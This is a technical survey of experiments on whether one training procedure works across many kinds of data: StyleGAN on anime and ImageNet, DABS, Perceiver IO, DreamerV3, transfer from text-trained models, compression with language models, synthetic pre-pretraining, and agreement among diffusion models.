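ProGAN eventually drew decent anime faces, but needed more than three weeks on Branwen's two graphics cards. NVIDIA released StyleGAN's code on 4 February 2019, and Branwen trained it on the same sort of data. *This Waifu Does Not Exist*, his account of the website he built to display the results, reports that one day of StyleGAN training gave better faces than three weeks of ProGAN, and that the improvement was larger for anime than for photographs. Meanwhile, other people put up sites showing generated cats, cars, rental listings and "fursonas" (cartoon animal characters), some using NVIDIA's trained models and others using models they had trained themselves. These sites are good evidence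 that one procedure can cover many kinds of picture, but they are little evidence of how often it fails, because people rarely build websites to display failed results.

People who credit the data and people who credit the design can both find support in this story. About a dozen procedures had access to similar drawings and nearly all of them failed, so the data alone was not enough. But ProGAN did succeed, though slowly, which fits Betker's view that a better architecture mainly reduces the computation needed to reach the same result. Branwen had only two graphics cards, and some of the networks he gave up on might have succeeded with a hundred times as much computing power.

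He says preparing the dataset is the hardest part of running StyleGAN. Ordinary face detectors don't work on anime, so he used one that another programmer had built for it. About 90% of its crops were excellent, 5% were faces too small or badly drawn to use, and 5% were other things, such as elbows and armpits. He deleted duplicates, and also black-and-white pictures because they had seemed to make his earlier networks unstable. He enlarged small faces with a program made for anime art, converted everything to 512 by 512 pixels, and recommends going through the worst pictures by hand. A trained discriminator can help by ranking the real pictures, since those it rates least likely to be real are often bad crops.

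Branwen compares his anime portrait generator with another hobbyist's furry portrait generator. The other hobbyist aligned the faces and filtered the data so heavily that only 50,000 pictures were left, while Branwen's generator had 300,000. The furry generator produced better portraits. It had also trained for longer, but Branwen attributes most of the difference to the cleaning.

This could count as a success for data or for domain-specific design, depending on how one classifies the cleaning. Preprocessing is part of the training procedure, and a detector that recognises anime faces contains knowledge of one domain, so the procedure did change between photographs and drawings. Betker could fairly reply that if the dataset is what counts, people should be choosing and cleaning pictures. In the network code, Branwen set only the picture size, the number of graphics cards and a few training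 options, and did not change the architecture.

### ImageNet and the repair

StyleGAN did badly when its training pictures had little in common. ImageNet contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as meerkats and chocolate sauce. At 256 by 256 pixels, the improved version, StyleGAN2, had an FID of 49.20 on ImageNet, much worse than the 6.95 of BigGAN, a larger adversarial network. Branwen and others suspected that the style-based design was too restrictive for such varied pictures.

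In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) blamed the training strategy instead. They started from StyleGAN3, then the latest version, and made one change after another. For this comparison, they trained each configuration on 128-by-128-pixel images for the equivalent of 15 days on a single graphics processor.

| Configuration, each including the changes above it | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 53.57 |
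| Discriminator sees pretrained features; fewer random inputs | 22.98 |
| Pretrained descriptions of the categories | 20.91 |
| Picture size grows in stages | 19.51 |
| A second pretrained network for the discriminator | 12.43 |
| A pretrained classifier guides the generator | 12.24 |

The biggest improvement came from the first change, which gave the discriminator the internal signals of a network already trained to classify images instead of raw pixels. Sauer and colleagues also cut the number of random inputs from 512 to 64, since other researchers had estimated that ImageNet pictures vary in only about 40 independent ways. This version produced nearly identical pictures within each category, and adding pretrained category descriptions made them more varied. The last step barely changed the FID but raised the inception score, a separate measure of picture quality, from 56.72 to 86.21.

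Fully trained, StyleGAN-XL reached an FID of 2.30 at 256 by 256 pixels, ahead of BigGAN and the best diffusion model in the comparison, which scored 3.94. Because both the training and the FID relied on image classifiers, Sauer and colleagues worried that the network might have learned only to score well with such classifiers. They recomputed the FID using a classifier with random weights, and StyleGAN-XL still led with 7.06, compared with 11.86 for the diffusion model and 75.24 for BigGAN.

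The repair shows that the style-based design could handle varied pictures. It was somewhat more than a change of training strategy, because the final generator was also three times as large as StyleGAN3 and the pretrained classifiers brought in knowledge from outside the training run. Sauer and colleagues report that StyleGAN-XL also set records on faces and on pictures of Pokémon, so the new procedure covers both kinds of data. But three researchers first had to diagnose the failure, and some regularisation (penalties that keep training stable) that helps on faces can do harm on ImageNet.

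Diffusion models have since replaced these systems for most purposes. Branwen's tutorial now opens with a notice that StyleGAN2 has been obsolete for anime since 2022 and refers readers to newer generators, several of them diffusion models.

### One method for seven kinds of data

The work above concerns only pictures. *DABS* (Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark to test whether a single procedure could learn from very different kinds of data. The benchmark is for *self-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by solving puzzles made from the data. The popular puzzles at the time were tied to particular domains. In one for photographs, a network had to recognise a picture after a program had altered its colours, which makes no sense for black-and-white X-rays. In one for text, the network had to fill in hidden words, but a sound recording doesn't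 come divided into words.

DABS has seven domains: natural images, English text, text in seven languages, speech, chest X-rays, wearable sensor readings, and captioned images. Competitors must use the same architecture, objective and evaluation method in every domain. They may not switch methods by hand or use distortions that differ between domains. Only a small input module may vary, which cuts each kind of input into pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers.

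Tamkin and colleagues tested two methods of their own on the same 12-layer transformer. e-Mix blends two examples in random proportions, and the network learns to make its output for the blend resemble its outputs for the two originals in the same proportions. ShED shuffles 15% of the pieces of an example among themselves, and the network learns to identify which ones moved. After pretraining, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs for labelled tasks such as identifying a speaker or spotting fluid around the lungs. They did the same with an untrained network for comparison. The scores average the results, mostly percentage accuracy, over the tasks in each domain.

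| Domain | Untrained network | e-Mix | ShED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 9.9 | 25.6 | 17.9 |
| English text | 42.3 | 44.1 | 48.4 |
| Speech | 24.9 | 41.8 | 36.5 |
| Multilingual text | 58.1 | 59.9 | 56.2 |
| Wearable sensors | 69.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| Images with captions | 51.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |

Pretraining helped in 13 of 14 cases. (The paper's text says that it appeared to hurt on captioned images, but the scores there rose slightly.) This supports procedure generality, though many of the gains are small, and Tamkin and colleagues concede that they are often modest compared with those of the best specialised methods. They also say that each method seems to do best in the field it came from, with e-Mix ahead on photographs and ShED, which descends from a method for text, ahead on English. The pattern is loose, because ShED also did best on X-ray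 images and scored below the untrained network on multilingual text.

The benchmark already includes some of the domain-specific work. It provides speech recordings as spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time, and it sets the tokenizers that split text into pieces and the size of the patches for images. A competitor can accurately say that the method is the same in every domain because the benchmark supplies the parts that have to differ.

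### The setting that would not stay fixed

A year later, *DABS 2.0*, by Tamkin, Banerjee and colleagues, added bacterial DNA, proteins, particle collisions, satellite images and semiconductor wafers. It compared ShED with two other methods. *Masked autoencoding* hides part of the input and has the network reconstruct it. Capri also hides part of the input, but the network only has to pick out the hidden piece from among the others. Each method hides or shuffles a fraction of the input, and the paper tested fractions of 15%, 50% and 85% on all twelve domains, in more than 500 runs.

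At least one method beat the untrained network in every domain, but the best setting varied widely. On bacterial DNA, masked autoencoding scored 39.0 when it hid half the input and about 26 at the other two settings, against 22.4 for the untrained network. On wearable sensors, ShED scored about 85 at both 15% and 85% but only 65.2 at 50%, which was worse than no training. Capri's training failed on the sensor and particle-collision data. One hypothesis is that more repetitive data need more hiding, since a missing patch of sky is usually easier to guess from its surroundings than a missing word. But the researchers found no clear pattern for choosing the method and setting in advance.

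This is a weaker kind of generality than a procedure that runs unchanged, but it still has some use. Someone who knows nothing about bacteria could try all three settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data. That takes three training runs instead of one, which is manageable for the small networks in DABS but hard to manage for a very large one.

Later work improved the scores and left some of the remaining choices to training. In *Modality-Agnostic Self-Supervised Learning with Meta-Learned Masked Auto-Encoder*, Jang, Tack and colleagues (2023) first gave the masked autoencoder a proper decoder, a few extra transformer layers that do the reconstruction. This change to the architecture assumed nothing about any particular domain, and it helped in all six domains. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 64.1% on identifying speakers, from 53.6% to 65.2% on bacterial DNA, from 44.7% to 61.3%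 on protein families, and by about a percentage point on sensors, satellite images and particle collisions.

Jang and colleagues then treated each example as a small learning problem. The network summarises the visible pieces, adjusts the summary by one step of gradient descent so that it better reconstructs those pieces and a few nearby ones, and then predicts the rest. A further term in the objective pulls the first summary towards the adjusted one. With both additions, speaker identification reached 79.8%, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method. They still chose the amount of masking separately for each dataset, which they list as a limitation.

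In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoders for Domain-Agnostic Self-Supervised Learning*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2024) let the network learn which parts of the input to hide. They report the best results to date on benchmarks in protein biology, chemistry and particle physics, without assumptions specific to any of these fields.

### Architectures for any input

DABS allows a different input module for each kind of data. Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tried to make these separate modules unnecessary in *Perceiver IO*. The obstacle was the amount of computation that long inputs require. A transformer compares every piece of the input with every other piece, so 2,048 pieces require about 4.2 million comparisons in each layer. Engineers therefore shorten the input beforehand, for instance by grouping letters into tokens, and how they do this depends on the domain.

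Perceiver IO reads the input into a smaller internal array, does most of its computation there, and then uses queries to produce whatever output the task requires. With 256 internal slots, reading 2,048 pieces of input takes about 524,000 comparisons, and each later layer takes 65,536. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the length of the input rather than its square, so the network can work on raw data.

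On GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, Perceiver IO scored 81.0 when it read text as raw bytes, the numerical codes for individual characters. BERT, the standard specialised transformer, scored 81.1 using tokens and about the same computation per example. When Jaegle and colleagues fed BERT bytes instead and shrank it to stay within the same computation limit, its score fell to 71.5. Perceiver IO also set a record on one benchmark for tracking the motion of pixels in video and worked in place of the transformer in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

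Perceiver IO needed nearly twice as many weights as BERT to match it, so its generality required more memory, though not more computation. Jaegle and colleagues also supplied some knowledge of each domain outside the architecture. When training on English, they hid whole words, which they defined as stretches of characters between spaces. That rule doesn't work for Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. To estimate pixel motion, they added the input at each queried point to the query because it helped.

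Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022) instead standardised the objective in *data2vec*. Their network receives a partly hidden input and predicts the internal signals that a version of itself produces from the full input. Because it predicts these signals rather than words, pixels or units of speech, the same learning method works for all three kinds of data. It matched or beat the leading methods on the main benchmarks for speech, images and text. Meta, where the team worked, released a more efficient version, *Data2vec 2.0*, later that year.

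### Games and control

In reinforcement learning, a system's data come from its environment and its own behaviour, so keeping the procedure and changing the data means putting the same learner into a different game.

The classic experiment is DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. They trained a separate network on each of 49 Atari games, with the same architecture and settings. Each network received the screen images and the score, and learned to estimate how much future reward each joystick action would bring. DQN outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before earning any points.

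Atari games award points on very different scales, and a learner tuned for rewards of 1 can become unstable when it receives a reward of 1,000. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This let DQN use the same settings for every game, but it also erased the difference between large and small rewards.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied the same approach to a far wider range of tasks. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, robot control, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft. It has three networks: a world model that learns to predict the result of each action, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor and critic train on 16-step sequences that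 the world model generates, while the system continues to gather real experience.

Much of the paper is about making fixed settings survive a change of domain. Where DQN cut off large rewards, DreamerV3 compresses them with the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1).$$

A reward of 10 becomes about 2.4, one of 10,000 becomes about 9.2, and a loss of 10,000 becomes about −9.2, so large values stay manageable and the network can still tell them apart. To balance trying new things against exploiting what already works, the algorithm measures the range $S$ between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns (the total future rewards) and divides the returns by $\max(1, S)$. This shrinks large returns to a standard size but leaves small ones unchanged, because magnifying them would mostly magnify noise. Earlier world models needed a different setting for visually complicated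 scenes than for simple games in which single pixels matter. Hafner and colleagues removed this need by switching off part of the objective whenever the network was already doing well enough on that part.

In the reported experiments, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across these benchmarks, including algorithms that experts had tuned for a single benchmark. It also clearly beat PPO, a widely used general algorithm, run with the one set of settings that worked best for it across all the domains. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a staged series of easier tasks. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools and dig deep underground, with little reward along the way.

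How reliably DreamerV3 finds diamonds depends on the measure. Hafner and colleagues count how many of their trained agents ever found a diamond, and they call the result reliable. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which proposes replacing part of the world model with a transformer, reports that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally and suggests that the original design may have too little long-term memory. The two descriptions are compatible, because an agent that finds one diamond in a long training run is included in Hafner and colleagues' count even if it finds none in most games.

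DreamerV3 is strong evidence that a designer doesn't have to start again for each new task, but it still took a lot of design. Hafner and colleagues tried other ways of balancing exploration and found no settings for them that were stable across domains, so the single configuration came at least partly from a search over these same tasks. The network also has separate encoders for images and lists of numbers. They report applying the algorithm to Minecraft unchanged, which makes that result a better test of generality than a good average over the other benchmarks.

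In a 2025 *Nature* paper, a DeepMind team including Junhyuk Oh and David Silver went further and used a computer to find the learning rule. The rule was a neural network that determined how agents updated their predictions and choices. Many agents learned with it in many environments, while an outer process adjusted the rule to increase their reward. A rule found on Atari games outperformed the human-designed rules on those games and beat several strong algorithms on benchmarks not used to find it. The procedure's bias came largely from data, as it did with the activation curves that Teney and colleagues learned, although people still chose the outer process and the environments.

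### Reading the results by column

All these experiments keep the procedure fixed and vary the data. If competence is some function $C(P, D)$ of the procedure $P$ and the data $D$, they measure $C(P_0, D)$ for one successful procedure $P_0$ and a range of datasets. When the scores are good on all of them, nobody needed to redesign $P_0$ for each domain. This is useful in practice to people who have, for example, sensor readings but no expert on sensors. But comparing these runs cannot reveal a bias that helps in every domain, because that bias is present in every run.

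Unusually, DABS ran several procedures on the same data, so its results also show the effect of changing the procedure. On the wearable sensors, the same transformer scored 79.5 after e-Mix and 88.7 after ShED. On the satellite images in DABS 2.0, masked autoencoding raised the score from 62.3 to as much as 86.3, while ShED lowered it at every setting. The decoder that Jang and colleagues added nearly doubled accuracy on speech. The data were the same in each comparison, so the procedure certainly affected the scores.

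A linear classifier on top of an untrained transformer identified people's activities from sensor readings 69.8% of the time. Part of that accuracy must come from the labelled examples, and part may come from the way a transformer mixes its inputs even with random weights. Separating the two would require training the same classifier directly on the raw readings.

These results are compatible with Betker's claim that the differences disappear with enough weights and training, because the DABS networks were small and each had only 100,000 steps of pretraining. The DABS results do show that the differences are large at a scale most laboratories can afford.

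## Experiments that move a trained network to unrelated data

Testing for transfer requires a network that has already been trained on other data. If a network trained on text learns photographs better than one that starts with random weights, the text weights must contain something useful outside text. Much of the dispute is about whether the network has learned a real skill or its weights are just a convenient size for further training.

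### A language model that reads pixels

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) moved GPT-2, which had been trained on text, to unrelated data such as photographs. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between pieces of the input, and feedforward layers (MLPs), which process each piece separately. Lu and colleagues froze the weights that both kinds of layer had learned from text. They trained new input and output layers, and also adjusted the layer normalisation and the numbers that mark each piece's position. For small photographs, this came to about 0.086% of the network's 124 million weights. None of the newly trained parts could pass information between pieces, so the network could compare two patches of a photograph only through attention layers trained on text.

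The frozen network recognised 98.0% of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 it scored 68.2%, and a larger frozen GPT-2 scored 72.1%, compared with 70.3% for a transformer trained from scratch. It assigned proteins to the correct one of 1,195 structural types 12.7% of the time, compared with 9% for a transformer trained from scratch.

Much of this performance didn't come from training on text. With random frozen weights, the same network scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10. A frozen random LSTM, an older design that reads its input one piece at a time, scored only 43.5% even after the researchers added several of the transformer's features, so the transformer architecture accounts for a good part of the score. Lu and colleagues also matched the average and spread of a random network's weights to GPT-2's in each layer. On proteins this recovered about half the benefit of pretraining, but on CIFAR-10 it did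 worse than ordinary random weights.

The comparison with training from scratch turned out to be unfair. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for almost every task. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates. They also fixed a bug in the code for one task, which asks for the result of nested operations on lists of numbers. The code had cut off long examples and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long ones impossible to solve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best learning rate.

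| Starting weights | Weights trained | Nested lists | Digits | CIFAR-10 in patches | CIFAR-10 pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Few | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| From text | Few | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random | All | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| From text | All | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Frozen networks did worse than fully trained ones on every task, usually by a wide margin. The original learning rate was just below the point at which fully trained networks broke down, and a lower rate reversed the ranking. But text pretraining helped every frozen network, and it raised the fully trained network's score on the pixel-by-pixel task by 5.8 points. So there is some transfer from text to images, though it clearly helped the fully trained networks on only one of the four tasks.

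### Turning a predictor into a compressor

Compression can measure how well a trained network predicts unfamiliar data without further training. Arithmetic coding assigns each possible message its own interval between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the probability the model gives that message. The compressed file is a binary fraction that identifies the interval.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through an example with the message AIXI. Their model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the slice runs from 0 to 0.45. After A, it gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the slice to between 0.09 and 0.36. The last two letters narrow it to between 0.322 and 0.341. The seven bits 0101010 stand for the numbers from 0.328 to 0.336, which all lie inside that slice, so they are enough to encode the message, which takes 32 bits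 as ordinary text. Someone with the same model can redraw the slices and recover the message. As in Goldblum and colleagues' compression of labels, each symbol takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so the length of the file is the language model's training objective summed over the message. A byte given a probability of one half takes one bit instead of eight, but a byte given one in a thousand takes about ten, so a bad predictor makes the file bigger.

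Delétang and colleagues applied this to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained on websites, code and books. They cut greyscale patches out of ImageNet photographs and short clips out of recorded speech, and turned the bytes into text characters the model could accept. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original gigabyte. For the standard lossless compressors PNG (for images), FLAC (for sound) and LZMA2 (the general-purpose method in 7-Zip), it gives the better result from two ways of dividing up the data.

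| Compressor | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model | Speech, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048 | 14,021 |
| PNG | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 29.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.) A model trained on text beat PNG at compressing images and FLAC at compressing speech. Its weights were fixed, so it could adapt only by using the earlier part of each 2,048-byte chunk to predict the rest.

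Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and decompression requires them. With the weights included, the compressed images are 140 times the size of the originals. At these rates, Chinchilla would overtake PNG only after about 1.3 terabytes of images, so a language model is not a practical way to compress one gigabyte of them. The size of the weights matters less for measuring transfer, because a model trained on text is unlikely to have the test images stored in its weights. The compression rates that exclude the weights therefore do measure how well it predicts unfamiliar data.

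Both specialised formats were weak baselines, however, since LZMA2 beat them here despite not being designed for images or sound. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) later applied the same method, with language models of 7 and 13 billion weights, to music, wildlife recordings and speech. FLAC compressed nearly all the collections better than the language models did. On one set of bird recordings, it shrank the files about sixfold, against fourfold for the language models. The clearest exception was a collection of spoken digits at low sound quality. Chinchilla's success with speech therefore doesn't extend to audio in general.

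Small models trained on text show no such transfer. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers of up to 3.2 million weights on Wikipedia, and these models expanded images and speech to between 1.3 and 2.3 times their original size. The models may have had too little training data, so Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained models of up to about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, sound or a mixture. They tested each model on a gigabyte from a different source and included the model's size in the compressed size.

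On kinds of data included in training, the models compressed speech to 48.7% of its size, compared with 53.8% for FLAC, and text to 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for LZMA2. They compressed images to 28.5%, which was better than PNG but slightly worse than the newer JPEG-XL at 26.0%. One model trained on all three kinds did almost as well on each as models trained on that kind alone, which strongly supports procedure generality. On kinds of data absent from training, the models failed to beat standard compressors. Adding other media to the training data didn't help. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus an equal amount of images or sound.

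Both sets of results can be right, because Chinchilla has about 3,500 times as many weights as the largest of these small models. Size clearly matters within the Chinchilla family, since the version with one billion weights compressed images only to 62.2% of their original size, worse than PNG. The variety of Chinchilla's training text may matter too, since websites and code contain tables, lists and long runs of numbers. Nobody in these studies trained small and large models on the same text to separate the two causes.

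### Brackets and automata before text

If some skills don't depend on subject matter, a model should be able to learn them from data that has none. Several groups have added a short stage before ordinary pretraining, usually called *pre-pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict sequences generated by a simple program. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered the final loss on text by about 0.6% in the largest experiment, which used a model with a billion weights. That is a drop of about 2% in perplexity ($e^{\text{loss}}$), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

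*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains using brackets, a cellular automaton and simple tasks such as sorting a list or removing duplicates from it. In one experiment, a model first trained on 2.1 million tokens of this material, equal to 0.3% of the web text that followed. It then needed only 55% of the web text to reach the usual loss. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for written-out mathematics. On small diagnostic tasks, the benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the symbols in each generated sequence. It also mostly vanished when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but not their arrangement, so the benefit on those tasks depended mostly on the arrangement.

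In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on sequences generated from a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small random network sets each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. Each sequence uses a new random network, so the language model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids. After 164 million tokens of this data, models with up to three billion weights were trained on text, code or mathematics. They generally reached 4–6% lower perplexity than ordinary models and needed up to 1.6 times fewer tokens to match them. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. With 32 attempts per problem, for example, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

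The studies disagree about which layers account for the gain. Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention layers or the MLPs from the first stage and reset the other kind to random values. Attention layers helped more with pure code and MLPs with English, while mixed material needed both. Lee and colleagues found that resetting attention did the most damage for both web text and code, and that keeping the MLPs hurt performance on web text. The two studies used different generated data, which may explain the disagreement. In vision, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, warmed up transformers on symbol sequences before training them on images. They report faster learning and better accuracy, even when the warm-up was combined with ImageNet pretraining. The benefit was mostly in the later layers, whereas ordinary visual pretraining mainly affects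 the early ones.

### How much of the gain survives

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial grammars, automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers before training them on text in English, Dutch and Chinese. Music and grammars lowered the loss most, and with the best first stages, models needed about 60% as many tokens to match the baseline. But scores on language tests hardly changed, and extra English text worked better than any of the substitutes. Even random numbers lowered the loss slightly. They have no pattern to learn, so this suggests that some of the benefit comes from better starting weights.

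Stern and colleagues tested that suspicion. They reproduced the automata result, with a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Then they used much smaller random starting values for the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Both models improved, but the ordinary one improved more, which closed the gap between them. Lee and colleagues had compared their method with a different improved initialisation and still found a benefit. That was a reasonable control, but it didn't test smaller starting values for the embeddings.

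Stern and colleagues also tested whether the generated data were worth the compute. Adding pre-pretraining on these data to a fixed amount of text helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even after tuning the initialisation, but not with a billion. When both methods had the same total compute, pre-pretraining never beat training only on text. Even repeated training on the same 100 million tokens of text worked better. The models also gradually lost what they had learned about the generated patterns once training moved on to text.

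Earlier studies put the text baseline at a disadvantage, which weakens the most surprising claim in this literature, that automata make a better first stage than text. These studies reset the optimizer's running averages between the stages for every model, and Stern and colleagues found that this reset harms a model that is only continuing with more text.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, by Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), is harder to reconcile with these results. They tested the bracket language on models of three sizes, from 500 million to seven billion weights, with four text collections. Nine of the 12 combinations gained at least 0.6 points in average score across ten benchmarks. With three billion weights, the first stage saved at least 21 billion tokens of text, and the benefit lasted through a run of 100 billion tokens. An equally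 long first stage on ordinary text gave almost no benefit.

However, Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the initialisation, and most of their results come from single runs. Stern and colleagues found no benefit in a run of 50 billion tokens, but that model had only 881 million weights. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the larger comparison with the better starting values. Until someone does, it remains unclear whether there is a lasting gain at scale, though the evidence for a gain when text is scarce is fairly good.

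### Looking back through the input

Where transfer occurs, much of the evidence points to one modest ability, that of finding an earlier passage that resembles the current one and reusing what followed it. Lee and colleagues counted the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that match patterns this way, and found 22 times as many in models trained on automata as in untrained ones. Jiang and colleagues gave small networks 30 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one symbol. Networks that had first been trained on brackets reached 98% accuracy, compared with about 10% for those that hadn't. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, benchmark scores rose only when the first stage of training improved retrieval from far back in the text. Scores didn't consistently rise with better judgement of grammar, which was the original explanation for why brackets help.

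Text, music and pictures all contain repetition, so this ability plausibly carries over between them. It could also help a text model compress images, since Chinchilla can use only its general abilities and the preceding pixels. But it falls far short of competence at images. On CIFAR-10, frozen GPT-2 scored about 11 points below a network trained from scratch. On text, generated data helped in several experiments, but when Stern and colleagues held total compute fixed, training only on real text did at least as well as any run that started with generated data. The results support a small domain-free component of competence that can help a model learn a new domain, but they give little reason to expect a model to be good at a domain missing from its training.

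These experiments also bear on Betker's claim that models with the same data end up the same. He would predict the forgetting that Stern and colleagues observed, where enough text erased the effects of a different start. But if the gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues report hold up, 500 training steps on brackets can still affect a model 100 billion tokens later. Betker could fairly answer that the brackets were part of the dataset, but he couldn't say the same of the embeddings' starting values, which changed how well Stern's models learned from identical text.

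## Image generators trained on the same data with different networks

Data determination, the claim that large models trained on the same data end up behaving the same whatever their architecture, is easiest to test on diffusion models. If the denoising program adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture. A researcher can therefore train two different networks on the same photographs, give both the same noise, and check whether they produce the same picture.

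### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

A diffusion model's training task, estimating the noise in a photograph, amounts to estimating the clean photograph. Let the training photographs be $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is

$$\hat{D}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\, x_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)},$$

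an average of the training photographs in which those closest to the noisy picture $x$ count most. Suppose there are only two photographs, and $x$ is closer to the first by 100 in squared distance. At $\sigma = 10$ the weights are 62% and 38%, so the estimate is a blend. At $\sigma = 1$ the first photograph outweighs the second by more than $10^{21}$ to one. As the noise falls, the average collapses onto a single photograph, and every step towards that photograph raises its weight further. A network that met its objective perfectly would only ever return pictures from its training set.

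Real diffusion models generate new images, so they must fall short of the optimum of their training objective. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, ask why these images are still sensible, since random errors would presumably produce nonsense. Adversarial networks raise the same puzzle, but for diffusion models the optimum is a formula that a computer can evaluate, so researchers can measure how a trained network departs from it. If different architectures depart from it in different ways, that counts against the view that training data alone determine what a model learns.

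### Seven models and one starting noise

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared seven diffusion models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 starting noises and computed a *reproducibility score*,

$$\text{RP} = P\big(\text{similarity}(x_1, x_2) > 0.6\big),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two models' pictures from one noise, and the similarity comes from a network built to detect copied images. Even a similarity of 0.4 means that two pictures look very much alike. The least similar pair of models scored 0.7, so any two of them drew near-copies from about seven noises in ten or more. A second score, based on the average difference between pixel values, was at least 0.68 for every pair.

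The seven models differed in training losses, ways of adding noise and sampling programs, but less in architecture. Six use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again. The seventh, U-ViT, is a transformer with the long shortcut connections of a U-Net. One of the U-Nets learned by distillation, imitating an existing diffusion model, so its agreement with the others is less surprising. Zhang and colleagues found similar agreement among models that generate ImageNet pictures of a requested category, though they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4 for that comparison.

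How closely different networks agreed depended on the size of the training set. Networks that were large relative to their data agreed because they had all memorised the same pictures and copied them, and their output closely matched that of the exact formula. The agreement fell with somewhat more data, then returned once there was enough data for the networks to produce new pictures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had learned the distribution behind the photographs. To test this on a known distribution, they used one trained diffusion model to generate a training set and trained a second model on it. The two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80. This is encouraging, although a distribution that came from a diffusion model may be unusually easy for another one to learn.

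The models agreed less on a task they hadn't trained for. Zhang and colleagues had them fill in missing parts of pictures, using a method that steers the denoising to match the parts that remain. U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but scores between the two groups dropped notably. The researchers suggest that the half-finished pictures look unlike anything in training, or that the steering method, which uses the network's gradients, exposes differences that don't appear in ordinary sampling.

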